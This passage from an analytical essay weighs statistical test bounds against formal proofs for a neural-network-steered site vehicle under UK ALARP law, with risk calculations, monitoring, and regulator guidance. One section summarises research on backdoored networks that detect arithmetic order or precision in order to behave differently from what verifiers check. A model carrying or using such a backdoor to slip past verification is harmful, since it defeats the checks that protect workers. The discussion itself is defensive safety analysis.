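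A proof also leaves some residual risk, so a certifier who rejects a statistical claim merely for that reason would have to reject a proof too. The proof is still stronger, because its residual risk comes from its assumptions, which engineers can list and check. If they all hold, the vehicle never enters the zone. With a statistical claim, the vehicle may still enter the zone on one manoeuvre in 10,000 even when every assumption is true.

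## When the assumptions behind the number may be wrong

The assumptions behind a statistical claim may be false, and neither ε nor β accounts for that. ε covers only the variation the engineer sampled, and β covers only the chance of an unlucky draw. Both are calculated with the simulator, the site and the network taken as given.

Any of these assumptions may be wrong. The simulator may give the tyres more grip than the real tyres have. The company may move the vehicle to a building with more windows, or retrain the network and keep using the old test results. There may also be a hazard that nobody listed and therefore nobody tested, such as plastic sheeting blowing across the route.

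### How doubt dominates the calculation

Let δ be the probability that the assumptions are false in some way that matters, and let *p* be the probability of failure on each manoeuvre if they are. The total probability that a random manoeuvre fails is then at most

(1 − δ)ε + δ*p*.

Suppose that ε is 10⁻⁴, that an assessor puts δ at 1 per cent, and that the vehicle would enter the work zone on one manoeuvre in ten if the assumptions were false. The total failure probability per manoeuvre is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the stated bound. Under the earlier conversion, the loader's yearly risk of death equals this probability, so it rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 910, which is above HSE's limit for workers.

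| Doubt (δ) | Failure probability if the assumptions are false (*p*) | Total per manoeuvre | Loader's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 per cent | 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 per cent | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 910 |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1 in 99 |

More testing of the same kind barely reduces the total risk. With 13.8 million clean runs instead of 138,000, the company could reduce ε to 10⁻⁶, but for δ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.1 the total would still be 1.001 × 10⁻³, just over the limit. The argument's fourth premise, that the claim bounds the real system's failure probability, is true only if the assumptions are, so the company has to include its doubt about them in the risk.

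δ is the weak point of the calculation, because it is as hard to support from experience as confidence in a proof. Without a long record of comparable claims, δ is a judgement, and the total is no more precise than that judgement. The formula is still useful because it shows that the company should now work on the assumptions rather than do more runs.

*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) includes a diagram of the ALARP regions with a window of uncertainty beside the estimated risk. The window widens if the analysts are less competent or their tools more limited. Safety engineers worry about the top of the window because it may reach into the unacceptable region. Regulators therefore often require an argument for confidence in the estimate as well as the estimate itself.

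Johnson and colleagues focus mainly on security. An attacker can make the real risk much higher than an estimate based only on accidents. On the industrial site, someone who tampered with the vehicle's position signal could cause the rare sequence of errors that random sampling almost never draws.

### Caution under HSE's framework

HSE's R2P2 distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty, and a statistical bound covers only some of them. "Knowledge uncertainty" comes from sparse data or random experimental error, and analysts can express it with confidence limits, as they do with β. "Modelling uncertainty" concerns whether the equations represent the real process. HSE's example is a model of crack growth in a pressure vessel, and the main safeguards it names are peer review and openness to rival models. If nobody can test the rival models, the assessor must rely on expert judgement.

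HSE treats ignorance separately, as a lack of awareness of the factors that matter. No calculation can correct for a hazard that nobody has identified, so HSE recommends involving people from many disciplines and exposing the analysis to outside views early. For the site vehicle, this could simply mean asking the loaders what blows or leaks onto the route or gets left there.

As uncertainty grows, HSE shifts from estimating likelihood towards assuming the worst. If the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, it assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. In less extreme cases, it builds credible scenarios, ranging from a "most likely" worst case to the worst case possible. It controls a suspected carcinogen, for example, as if exposure will cause cancer. HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it accepts that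 a persistent lack of evidence may be informative after a thorough search.

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take preventive action. HSE invokes the principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the uncertainty is so great that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue the risk assessment. The site vehicle meets the first condition because it can kill. It probably doesn't meet the second, because engineers can simulate it, drive it and measure how its sensors fail. A certifier would therefore have reason to make cautious assumptions about *p* and δ, but not to ignore the test results.

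Putting more weight on consequences helps because some precautions work however wrong the assumptions are, and the company does not need to know which one might fail. Suppose a mechanical governor limits the vehicle's speed, so that a collision kills the loader once in 200 times instead of once in two. The loader's risk falls by a factor of 100 in every row of the table, and the 1 in 910 becomes 1 in 91,000. HSE likewise presses for inherently safer design where a failure would have serious consequences, to reduce reliance on added safety systems and procedures.

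Assessors can also be too cautious. One defence of the gross disproportion factor is that companies may underestimate risks, so an assessor who assumes a pessimistic *p* and then applies a factor of 10 may count the same doubt twice. HSE says that the bias towards safety should reflect a proper judgement of the caution needed, and it warns against "paralysis by analysis", where the need for more information becomes an excuse to postpone a decision. It also considers risks that a precaution might create or increase, which here would include the risk from whatever replaces the vehicle.

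### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, argues that a probability is incomplete without a judgement of the knowledge behind it. In *Risk assessment and risk management* (2016), he describes a decision-maker who receives the same probability in two cases, one with strong background knowledge and the other with weak. The decision-maker could not tell the cases apart from the probabilities alone, so Aven recommends reporting the strength of knowledge alongside the probability. To judge that strength, analysts consider whether they can justify their assumptions, how much reliable and relevant data they have, whether experts agree, and how well anyone understands the phenomena involved.

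Suppose two suppliers each offer a steering network with an ε of 10⁻⁴. One tested its network on real vehicles at a dozen sites over several winters. The other used a simulator that it has never checked against a real vehicle. By Aven's criteria, the first claim rests on strong knowledge and the second on weak knowledge. Derbyshire and Aven (2024), in *Out of sight but still in mind*, warn against dismissing a highly consequential event because it was assigned a low probability based on little knowledge.

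They add that a major decision can itself change what people know and what could happen. Installing the vehicle is such a decision. The company may have measured how often the loader was in the work zone before the vehicle arrived, but a loader who comes to trust the vehicle may walk closer to it.

A separate rating is useful even if an assessor accounts for weak knowledge by using a larger δ in the formula. Aven accepts that an analyst can always assign a probability, but points out that a single figure can make the analyst's knowledge seem stronger than it is. An interval would reflect that knowledge more accurately. If the assessor can say only that δ is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the loader's yearly risk is between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 when *p* is 0.1. The upper limit for workers lies inside that range, so the assessor cannot tell from the calculation whether the risk is tolerable.

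A rating of "weak" doesn't settle it either, because HSE's limits are numbers and there is no agreed way to compare them with a verbal judgement. Thekdi and Aven (2025) found that the risk analysts they surveyed preferred descriptions that included uncertainty and strength of knowledge, but this isn't evidence that such descriptions lead to better decisions. The rating is most useful as a prompt for action. A checklist by Aven includes whether anyone has tried to strengthen weak knowledge, and whether anyone has checked the judgement that an event is too improbable to consider. A certifier could apply both checks to the second supplier's claim, and give it less credit until the supplier has compared the simulator with a vehicle.

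### Bounds that allow for limited change

Statisticians can build some doubt about the operating conditions into the bound. The easiest case is a change the company can measure. If low sun affects 3 per cent of manoeuvres at a new site and 1 per cent at the old one, an engineer can give each low-sun run three times the weight. Weighted conformal prediction makes this kind of correction, but Huang and colleagues note that it requires known likelihood ratios, meaning how much more common each condition is in use than in the data. Weighting can't help with a condition that never occurred in the data.

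If the company knows only that the new conditions are fairly similar to the old, it can use a bound that holds for every distribution within a chosen distance τ of the sampled one. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, apply this idea to the gap between a simulator and a real machine. They train a neural network on simulated runs to predict whole trajectories, then compute the set of trajectories it could predict from the permitted starting states. They enlarge this set by a margin, calibrated on further simulated runs and increased to allow for τ.

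One measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A failure with a 2 per cent probability in simulation then has a probability of at most 2 per cent plus τ in reality. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 5 per cent on the real machine when τ is 3 per cent, the engineer has to achieve about 2 per cent in the simulator. If τ is as large as the desired failure bound ε, no guarantee is possible.

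For the site vehicle, τ must therefore be below 10⁻⁴. With τ at half that value, the company would need 276,000 clean simulated runs instead of 138,000. Running them is easy, but justifying τ is much harder. A condition missing from the simulator that arises on one real manoeuvre in 10,000 is enough to put the distance at 10⁻⁴. To rule out such a condition by observation, at 99 per cent confidence, the company would have to watch 46,000 real manoeuvres, and from that many it could count failures directly. The method makes an unstated assumption about the simulator explicit, which is an improvement, but the company still needs evidence for it.

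Total variation can also exaggerate a harmless change. If the vehicle's position errors cluster tightly around 2 centimetres at one site and 5 centimetres at another, the two distributions barely overlap and τ is close to 1, although an extra 3 centimetres of margin would cover the difference. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, describes an alternative based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows most errors to move slightly and a small share to move arbitrarily far. An engineer can cover the slight movements by widening the margin, so only the small share counts against ε.

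Retraining the controller changes the conditions in a narrower way. The new network may take the vehicle to different places at different speeds, but the errors at any given place and speed stay the same. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses this distinction by dividing the states into regions and calibrating an error bound for each. It then widens each bound according to the size of the region and an assumed limit on how sharply the errors change from one state to another.

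With bounds like these for its camera, the company could retrain the steering network without recalibrating the camera, as long as the vehicle stayed in regions with enough data. It would have to repeat the reachability analysis for the new network. The method would fail if the lens were dirty, because dirt changes the errors even at the same place and speed.

### Comparing the simulator with the vehicle

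A company can reduce δ by comparing simulated runs with real ones. Suppose it drives the vehicle 1,000 times, replays each run in the simulator from the same start and on the same floor, and finds that the real and simulated positions never differ by more than 20 centimetres. The formula for failure-free testing gives, at 99 per cent confidence, a probability of at most 0.46 per cent that the difference on a new run exceeds 20 centimetres. The engineer can then enlarge every work zone by 20 centimetres in the simulator and repeat the 138,000 runs.

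If all of those are clean, the bound for the real vehicle is 0.01 per cent from the simulation plus 0.46 per cent from the comparison. The total is 47 times the simulated ε, and nearly all of it comes from the comparison, which is the smaller experiment. To reduce the comparison's part to 0.01 per cent, the company would need about 46,000 paired runs, which at five minutes each would take 160 days of continuous driving.

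The sum is pessimistic, since a large difference makes the vehicle enter a work zone only if it is already close to one. Engineers may also have physical reasons to think that the difference stays small, such as measurements of tyre grip on every floor surface. But those reasons are part of the knowledge that Aven wants companies to report, and a certifier can't learn them from the number of simulated runs.

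Real driving can show that a simulator is wrong more easily than it can show that it is right. Suppose the simulator predicts that the vehicle will come within half a metre of a work zone on one manoeuvre in 100. If the simulator is right, the company should see about 100 such approaches in 10,000 real manoeuvres, give or take 20. If it sees 200, the simulator is wrong, and the company has learned this without any vehicle entering a work zone. If it sees 100, the simulator has passed a fair test of ordinary driving, but it might still misrepresent the rare swerves that take a vehicle into a work zone.

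Simulating a camera is harder than simulating tyres. Engineers can train a generative model to produce artificial images, but Geng and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether such models are valid substitutes for the real environment. With their own method, a company could record perception errors on a real vehicle instead of using artificial images.

### Monitoring the assumptions in service

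Some assumptions fail only after the vehicle has started work, and a runtime monitor can check for this. The monitor might compare the commanded turn with the measured one to detect a slippery floor, or check the brightness of the camera image to detect low sun. When a reading is outside the range the engineers tested, the vehicle slows down or stops. If the monitor catches nine-tenths of the manoeuvres on which false assumptions would otherwise cause an entry, the second term of the formula falls to a tenth of its value. The total in the main example then drops from 1.1 × 10⁻³ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

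These checks cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. A broader monitor predicts a set of positions for the vehicle and records how often the vehicle leaves it. If ε is 5 per cent, the vehicle should leave the set in about 5 runs out of 100. Chance alone would produce 15 or more exits in 100 independent runs only about once in 7,000 times, so that result would give the company good reason to suspect its assumptions, even before it knew the cause.

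For this purpose, a loose bound is better than a tight one. A vehicle with ε = 10⁻⁴ enters the work zone 0.4 times a year on average. If the true rate were five times as high, the company would still wait six months on average for the first entry, and that one entry would be weak evidence that the rate was higher than claimed.

Large errors are easier to catch, and this changes the earlier calculation considerably. With *p* = 0.1, the vehicle would enter the work zone about 400 times a year, and the figure of 1 in 910 assumes that the company lets it. In practice, the first entry would probably come during the first shift. Suppose the emergency stop records each time the vehicle crosses the line, and the company withdraws the vehicle after the first crossing. The chance that this one entry kills the loader is

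0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00025.

With δ at 1 per cent, the doubt then adds only 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the loader's yearly risk, and the total stays close to 1 in 10,000. Recording and reacting to entries can therefore be worth more than a large reduction in ε, but recording them without reacting does not lower the risk. HSE makes the same point about inspecting a critical component, which reduces uncertainty about whether it will fail but makes failure less likely only if somebody acts on the result.

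The calculation assumes that the emergency stop still works when the other assumptions are false. If a wrong map caused both the network and the stop to fail, the monitor would also fail to record the entries. The loader would be present for about 20 of the 400 entries a year, and would almost certainly die if nobody intervened. A 1 per cent chance that the map is wrong in this way would therefore mean a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, ten times the limit. The company should look hardest for mistakes that could affect the network, the stop and the monitor together.

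Monitors also have drawbacks. If a monitor stops the vehicle unnecessarily on 1 per cent of manoeuvres, the site will have 40 false alarms a year, and staff may be tempted to switch it off. As with the emergency stop, the company would have to retest the monitor with every retrained network.

### Sound bounds have assumptions too

Defenders of statistical claims can reply that a proof's model of the vehicle may be wrong too. With a proof, ε is zero and the formula reduces to δ*p*. If δ is 1 per cent and *p* is 0.1, as before, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻³ with the statistical claim and 10⁻³ with a proof, so the proof removes only 9 per cent of the estimated risk.

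Even the model of the network may be wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact mathematical output without bounding the output a computer produces when running it. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In one common format with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

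To show that the difference can matter, they built networks with hidden backdoors that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change the network's behaviour in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The attack they cite from Jia and Rinard required the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision, but theirs does not. A proof in exact arithmetic would not help unless the deployed network used it too. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as one possible solution.

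This is a serious problem for a company that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust. It matters less for a network the company trained itself, because ordinary rounding differences are tiny and would seldom move a vehicle across a safety margin of several centimetres. The problem also slightly favours statistical testing, because tests run on the vehicle's own computer include its rounding.

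The two kinds of evidence are still not equally exposed to doubt.

| What goes wrong | Statistical bound | Sound bound |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the vehicle is inaccurate | May fail, if the runs were simulated | May fail |
| A tested condition becomes more common | May fail | Still holds |
| The company retrains the network | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| Nobody listed a hazard | May fail | May fail |
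| The vehicle's computer rounds differently | Still holds, if the tests used that computer | May fail |

The second row is the proof's main advantage. A sound bound that covers low sun holds whether low sun affects 1 per cent of manoeuvres or all of them, so the company does not need to know the operational profile. The comparison above used the same δ for both kinds of evidence, which is too favourable to the statistical claim if the company is unsure how often each condition occurs. If three-quarters of its doubt concerns these frequencies, a proof would reduce δ from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and the total would fall from 1.1 × 10⁻³ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ with *p* unchanged. If the company mainly doubts its model of the tyres, it would do better to measure the tyres.

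## Whether stronger verification is itself reasonably practicable

The company could do other things besides measuring the tyres and relying on its statistical bound. The argument's fifth premise, that no further measure is reasonably practicable, holds only if the company has a good reason for refusing each of them.

### What else the company could do

The company could replace the network with a simpler controller. Software may be able to prove that a short set of steering rules, or a very small network, stays out of the work zones for a whole delivery. But the simpler controller may drive worse. For example, if it stops whenever it is unsure of its position, the site gets fewer deliveries.

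The company could also keep the network and prove less about it. Sound bounds loosen with time, so a proof covering two seconds may succeed when one covering five minutes would fail. Suppose the vehicle can brake to a halt within a second. Once a second, its computer checks that no state it could enter in the next two seconds, braking included, lies in a work zone. If the check fails, the vehicle brakes and stops within the period the previous check covered. Another option is to prove safety for part of the state space, such as every approach on a dry floor, and test the rest statistically.

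A verified fallback would take over when the network makes a dangerous choice. One might be built on the method of Xu and colleagues, who compute a series of sets backwards from the target. From any state in one set, some permitted steering command takes the vehicle into the next set toward the target, whatever disturbance occurs within assumed limits. Xu and colleagues used the sets to train a network that aims for the middle of each. A company could instead check the network's commands against the sets while the vehicle is moving, and override any command that might take the vehicle outside the next set. The override needs a controller that finds a safe command in time, and Xu and colleagues warn that such controllers may require too much computation for real-time use.

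The company could also run more tests, which would only measure how safe the loader is, or confine the loader to a smaller area, which would make it safer.

| Option | Does it lower the risk? | Does it lower uncertainty about the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler controller with a full proof | Only if it steers more safely than the network | Yes |
| Proof for a short time or part of the state space | Only if the vehicle or the company acts on it | Yes |
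| More test runs | Only if they reveal a fault and somebody fixes it | Yes |
| Verified fallback | Yes | Yes, because less depends on the network |
| Smaller operating area | Yes | Yes, because there are fewer situations to test |

Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013), in *Interpreting ALARP*, point out that much safety engineering raises confidence in a product without changing it. Another million failure-free runs would not change a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵.

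They also caution against judging each hazard separately. Companies commonly argue that a system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is, but a precaution against one hazard can increase another. A barrier that keeps the vehicle away from the loader might push forklift trucks into the loader's aisle. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a verification tool that costs too much for one machine may be worth buying for several. They therefore compare whole combinations of measures. If a combination has risk *R* and cost *C*, it is ALARP when no alternative with a lower risk *R*′ either costs no more or satisfies

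(*R* − *R*′) / (*C*′ − *C*) > *k*,

where *C*′ is the alternative's cost and *k* is the risk reduction per pound at which the extra cost stops being grossly disproportionate.

### What information is worth

This comparison works for a barrier because an engineer can estimate how many deaths the barrier would avert, but it assigns no value to a test that leaves the vehicle unchanged. Value-of-information analysis values such a test by estimating how much knowing the result would improve the company's decisions.

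Suppose twenty people work along the route and the vehicle will run for ten years. If the claim about the network is right, each worker's yearly risk of death is 1 in 100,000. If it is wrong, the risk is 1 in 1,000. A fallback that removes the risk completely costs £60,000. At HSE's 2008 value and a disproportion factor of 3, the risk without the fallback counts as a cost of £9,900 if the claim is right and £990,000 if it is wrong. Before deciding, the company could pay for a study that would show for certain whether the claim is right.

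| Chance that the claim is wrong | Best choice without the study | Most the study could be worth | How the study might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Refuse the fallback | £18,600 | It might show that the workers need the fallback |
| 10 per cent | Buy the fallback | £45,090 | It might show that the company can save £60,000 |

At 2 per cent, the study would make the workers safer on average. At 10 per cent, it is worth more than twice as much but would make them slightly less safe, because without the study the company would buy the fallback. If the fallback cost only £5,000, the company should buy it whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing. A high value of information is therefore no evidence that a study would protect anyone, and a company shouldn't commission one to delay a precaution it can already justify.

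### A network that inspects welds

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies value-of-information analysis to machine learning. Three of the five researchers list HSE as an affiliation. The paper borrows the idea of "model risk" from banking and defines it as the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs. A model whose outputs nobody uses has no model risk, so the analysis begins with the decision that the model informs.

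Their example is a neural network that sorts radiographs (X-ray images) of welds into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity, and lack of penetration, where weld metal is missing from the joint. They tested it on 246 images and compared three inspection schemes. In manual inspection, a person examines every image for £350 and never makes a mistake. In automated inspection, the company repairs whatever defects the network reports. In the hybrid scheme, a person checks only the images in which the network reports cracking or lack of penetration, the more serious defects.

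Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. Missing a lack of penetration in a weld costs £97,500 on average. Roughly three-quarters of the resulting failures are leaks, which cost about £50,000 each, and the rest are ruptures, which cost £240,000 on average. A missed crack costs half that overall average of £97,500, and missed porosity costs a tenth of it.

| True state of the weld | Correct in the test | Manual (£ per image) | Automated (£ per image) | Hybrid (£ per image) |
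|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 72 of 77 | 350 | 93 | 44 |
| Cracking | 62 of 64 | 1,350 | 3,156 | 3,441 |
| Porosity | 37 of 45 | 850 | 2,424 | 2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 of 60 | 3,350 | 4,502 | 4,825 |

These expected costs account for the small size of the test. The network found all 60 cases of lack of penetration, but Di Francesco and colleagues started from a prior in which every combination of error rates was equally likely. Even after the test, this leaves a 1 in 64 chance that the network will pass such a weld as sound. Each such error costs £97,500, so the risk adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each image and makes manual inspection the cheapest choice for that defect.

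Manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect, and the hybrid scheme is cheapest for sound welds. As with the steering network, the best choice for a whole project therefore depends on the operational profile, in this case on how many welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid scheme costs less once about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues then calculated how much it would be worth to know the network's reliability exactly. For sound welds it was worth nothing, because the hybrid scheme would stay the best choice. It was worth most for lack of penetration, where the expected costs of the three schemes were close enough for better information to change the decision. For a project with 100 radiographs showing that defect, further verification was worth up to £5,107. They propose that model risk has reached ALARP when further verification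 would cost more than it is worth.

The £5,107 is the most that perfect information would be worth, and real tests provide much less information. If an inspector has to confirm each new test image at £350, the money would buy 14 images. On the published costs, the network would have to classify about 211 more images of this defect without an error before automation became the better choice. Manual inspection would still be cheaper after 14 correct results, so the test would have no value.

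The figure also seems too high. Recalculating from the published inputs gives about £3,300 if verification reveals only the network's error rates. The result is about £5,100 only if verification also reveals how much each failure would cost, which no test of the network could show.

More seriously, the £5,107 measures a potential saving, not a reduction in risk. Manual inspection is already the best choice for these welds and is assumed to miss nothing, so more verification could only show that the network is good enough to replace the inspector and save the fee. A company that declines to pay for it has shown that it can't save money that way, but not that its risk is ALARP. The proposed rule makes more sense when the current choice is the risky one, as with the vehicle at 2 per cent doubt.

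The comparison of expected costs also leaves out gross disproportion. If every defect were a crack, the hybrid scheme would be cheaper once 87.2 per cent of welds were sound. If the failure costs represent harm to people and the company multiplies them by 3, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent. A project with 90 per cent sound welds would use the hybrid scheme under the published method but keep manual inspection under the usual legal test. Multiplying the value of information by 3 would not correct this, because the heavier weighting makes manual inspection more clearly the right choice for lack of penetration, and the value of information falls from £3,300 to about £1,100.

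Di Francesco and colleagues admit that perfect inspectors are unrealistic and chose them as the hardest standard for the network to meet. This assumption is cautious about automation, but it leaves out the risk in existing practice. If inspectors missed more than about 1.2 per cent of cases of lack of penetration, automated inspection would already be cheaper for that defect. The method can use realistic error rates, but a company would need to measure those of its own inspectors to apply it properly.

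### Separate claims for tolerability and ALARP

Comparing total costs can hide whether a risk is tolerable at all. Bloomfield and colleagues' safety case templates avoid this by making tolerability and ALARP separate claims. They wrote the templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, with systems in mind that included an autonomous vehicle for carrying equipment over roads and grass.

The templates break the argument into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. To show that a system's safety requirements are valid, a developer must show that meeting them would make the risk both tolerable and ALARP. Evidence of tolerability includes a risk assessment, simulation and experience with similar systems. The developer of a learned component must also convert its performance on trial data into a probability of failure, which Bloomfield and colleagues expect to be difficult.

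To support the ALARP claim, the developer must first identify the potential controls through hazard analysis and then justify which of them are practicable. For the site vehicle, a credible ε would support only the claim that the risk is tolerable. An assessor could challenge the company's list of controls, for instance by asking whether anyone had considered a fallback controller. The templates record such challenges as "defeaters" (reasons a claim might not hold), which the developer must answer.

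More verification should be considered as a potential control. Bloomfield and colleagues judge that one form of it, driving millions of miles on real roads to reduce uncertainty about the risk, would take too much time and money to be practicable. They offer no calculation for this, and a manufacturer with thousands of vehicles might reach a different conclusion.

They also considered mathematical proofs that small changes to a particular input cannot change a network's answer. They concluded that these proofs added only limited confidence, because such changes pose very little practical risk to autonomous vehicles. A company that doubts its map of the work zones would gain nothing from such a proof, however cheap it became.

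### When no good practice exists

Most companies never have to defend a list like this, because they can follow relevant good practice. Little such practice exists for learned controllers. In 2023, ONR ran a trial of how it might regulate AI and found "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) still described a possible lack of consensus on how to assure AI. That report covers a project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of image-recognition networks.

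Standards have begun to appear. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for ONR, lists ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety and AI, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, both from 2024. But the consultancy's route map for ONR says that AI standards are not yet mature enough to provide a solid basis for assessing deployed systems. Bloomfield and colleagues had warned that a developer could comply with all available guidance and still be unsure whether it had covered good practice.

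The legal duty applies whether or not good practice exists, so a company cannot escape it by arguing that without an accepted standard nobody can say what the law requires. HSE says that the Health and Safety at Work Act applies whatever technology a company uses, including AI. A company with no good practice to follow has to work out what the duty requires from first principles, and ONR then expects a more rigorous comparison of options.

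The legal standard therefore stays the same, but proving compliance takes more work. A company that is prosecuted has to prove it could not reasonably have done more, so it also bears most of the uncertainty about what a court would accept. That seems fair when the company chose an unfamiliar controller over one with an established record, but it could discourage companies from installing a network that is safer than the old controller.

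Menon and colleagues found no consensus on whether an ALARP assessment should use the worst-case or the expected estimate of a risk. Suppose the company's best estimate of each worker's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, but it can only demonstrate that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000. For the same twenty workers over ten years, with a disproportion factor of 3, removing the risk is worth £9,900 on the best estimate and £99,000 on the demonstrated bound. A £50,000 fallback would therefore be grossly disproportionate on the best estimate but required on the bound. Better verification could resolve this by bringing the two figures together, which may be the strongest practical reason for a company to pay for it. Until then, a company that wants to refuse a precaution would be wise to use the higher figure.

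Regulators expect companies to deal with the uncertainty through extra protection. In its sandboxing report, ONR requires the risk from a new technology to be demonstrably tolerable and ALARP even with any uncertainty about it, and suggests additional measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation. For the site vehicle, these might be a low speed limit and a route away from people, which the company could relax as evidence accumulates. ONR's route map recommends developing assurance methods for systems with limited control before fully autonomous ones. It also warns that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical uses, so keeping the old controller should remain an option.

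The gap may narrow. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27 and wants to reach the point where AI risk is "no longer novel". ONR expects that some new techniques may in time become recognised good practice.

### Whether faster tools raise the standard

Good practice can also become stricter as technology improves. The Ministry of Defence procedure *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* says that a new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A tool that appears next year would not put the company in breach today, but the company would have to consider it at its next review of the risk.

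A faster tool reduces the cost of a proof by less than its speed suggests. Cutting a computation from four and a half hours to 79 seconds saves very little money. The larger costs are engineers' time to model the vehicle and, if the tool cannot handle the existing network, replacing that network. Speed matters most when it makes a previously infeasible proof possible. A new record on a small benchmark doesn't make a proof practicable for every vehicle.

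When the cost falls, the date a measure becomes compulsory also depends on how long the vehicle will stay in use. Suppose each of the twenty workers faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a fully verified controller would remove it. With a disproportion factor of 3, removing the risk is worth £9,900 for each year the vehicle remains in use. The controller costs £200,000 now, and its price halves every year.

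| Year | Price of the verified controller | Threshold if the vehicle has ten years left now | Threshold if it has four years left now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £200,000 | £99,000 | £39,600 |
| Next year | £100,000 | £89,100 | £29,700 |
| In two years | £50,000 | £79,200 | £19,800 |
| In three years | £25,000 | £69,300 | £9,900 |

The company could refuse the controller this year and next for the vehicle with ten years left, but would have to buy it the year after. It would never have to fit the controller to the vehicle with four years left. Any new vehicle it bought in two years' time would need a fresh comparison, probably with a lower price, because there would be no old controller to remove.

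Premise 5 can therefore be true of one vehicle and false of another with the same network, and it can stop being true without any change to the vehicle or its network. ONR may accept an argument based on a short remaining life if the end date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away, so a company that kept postponing the vehicle's retirement would lose its reason for refusing the controller.
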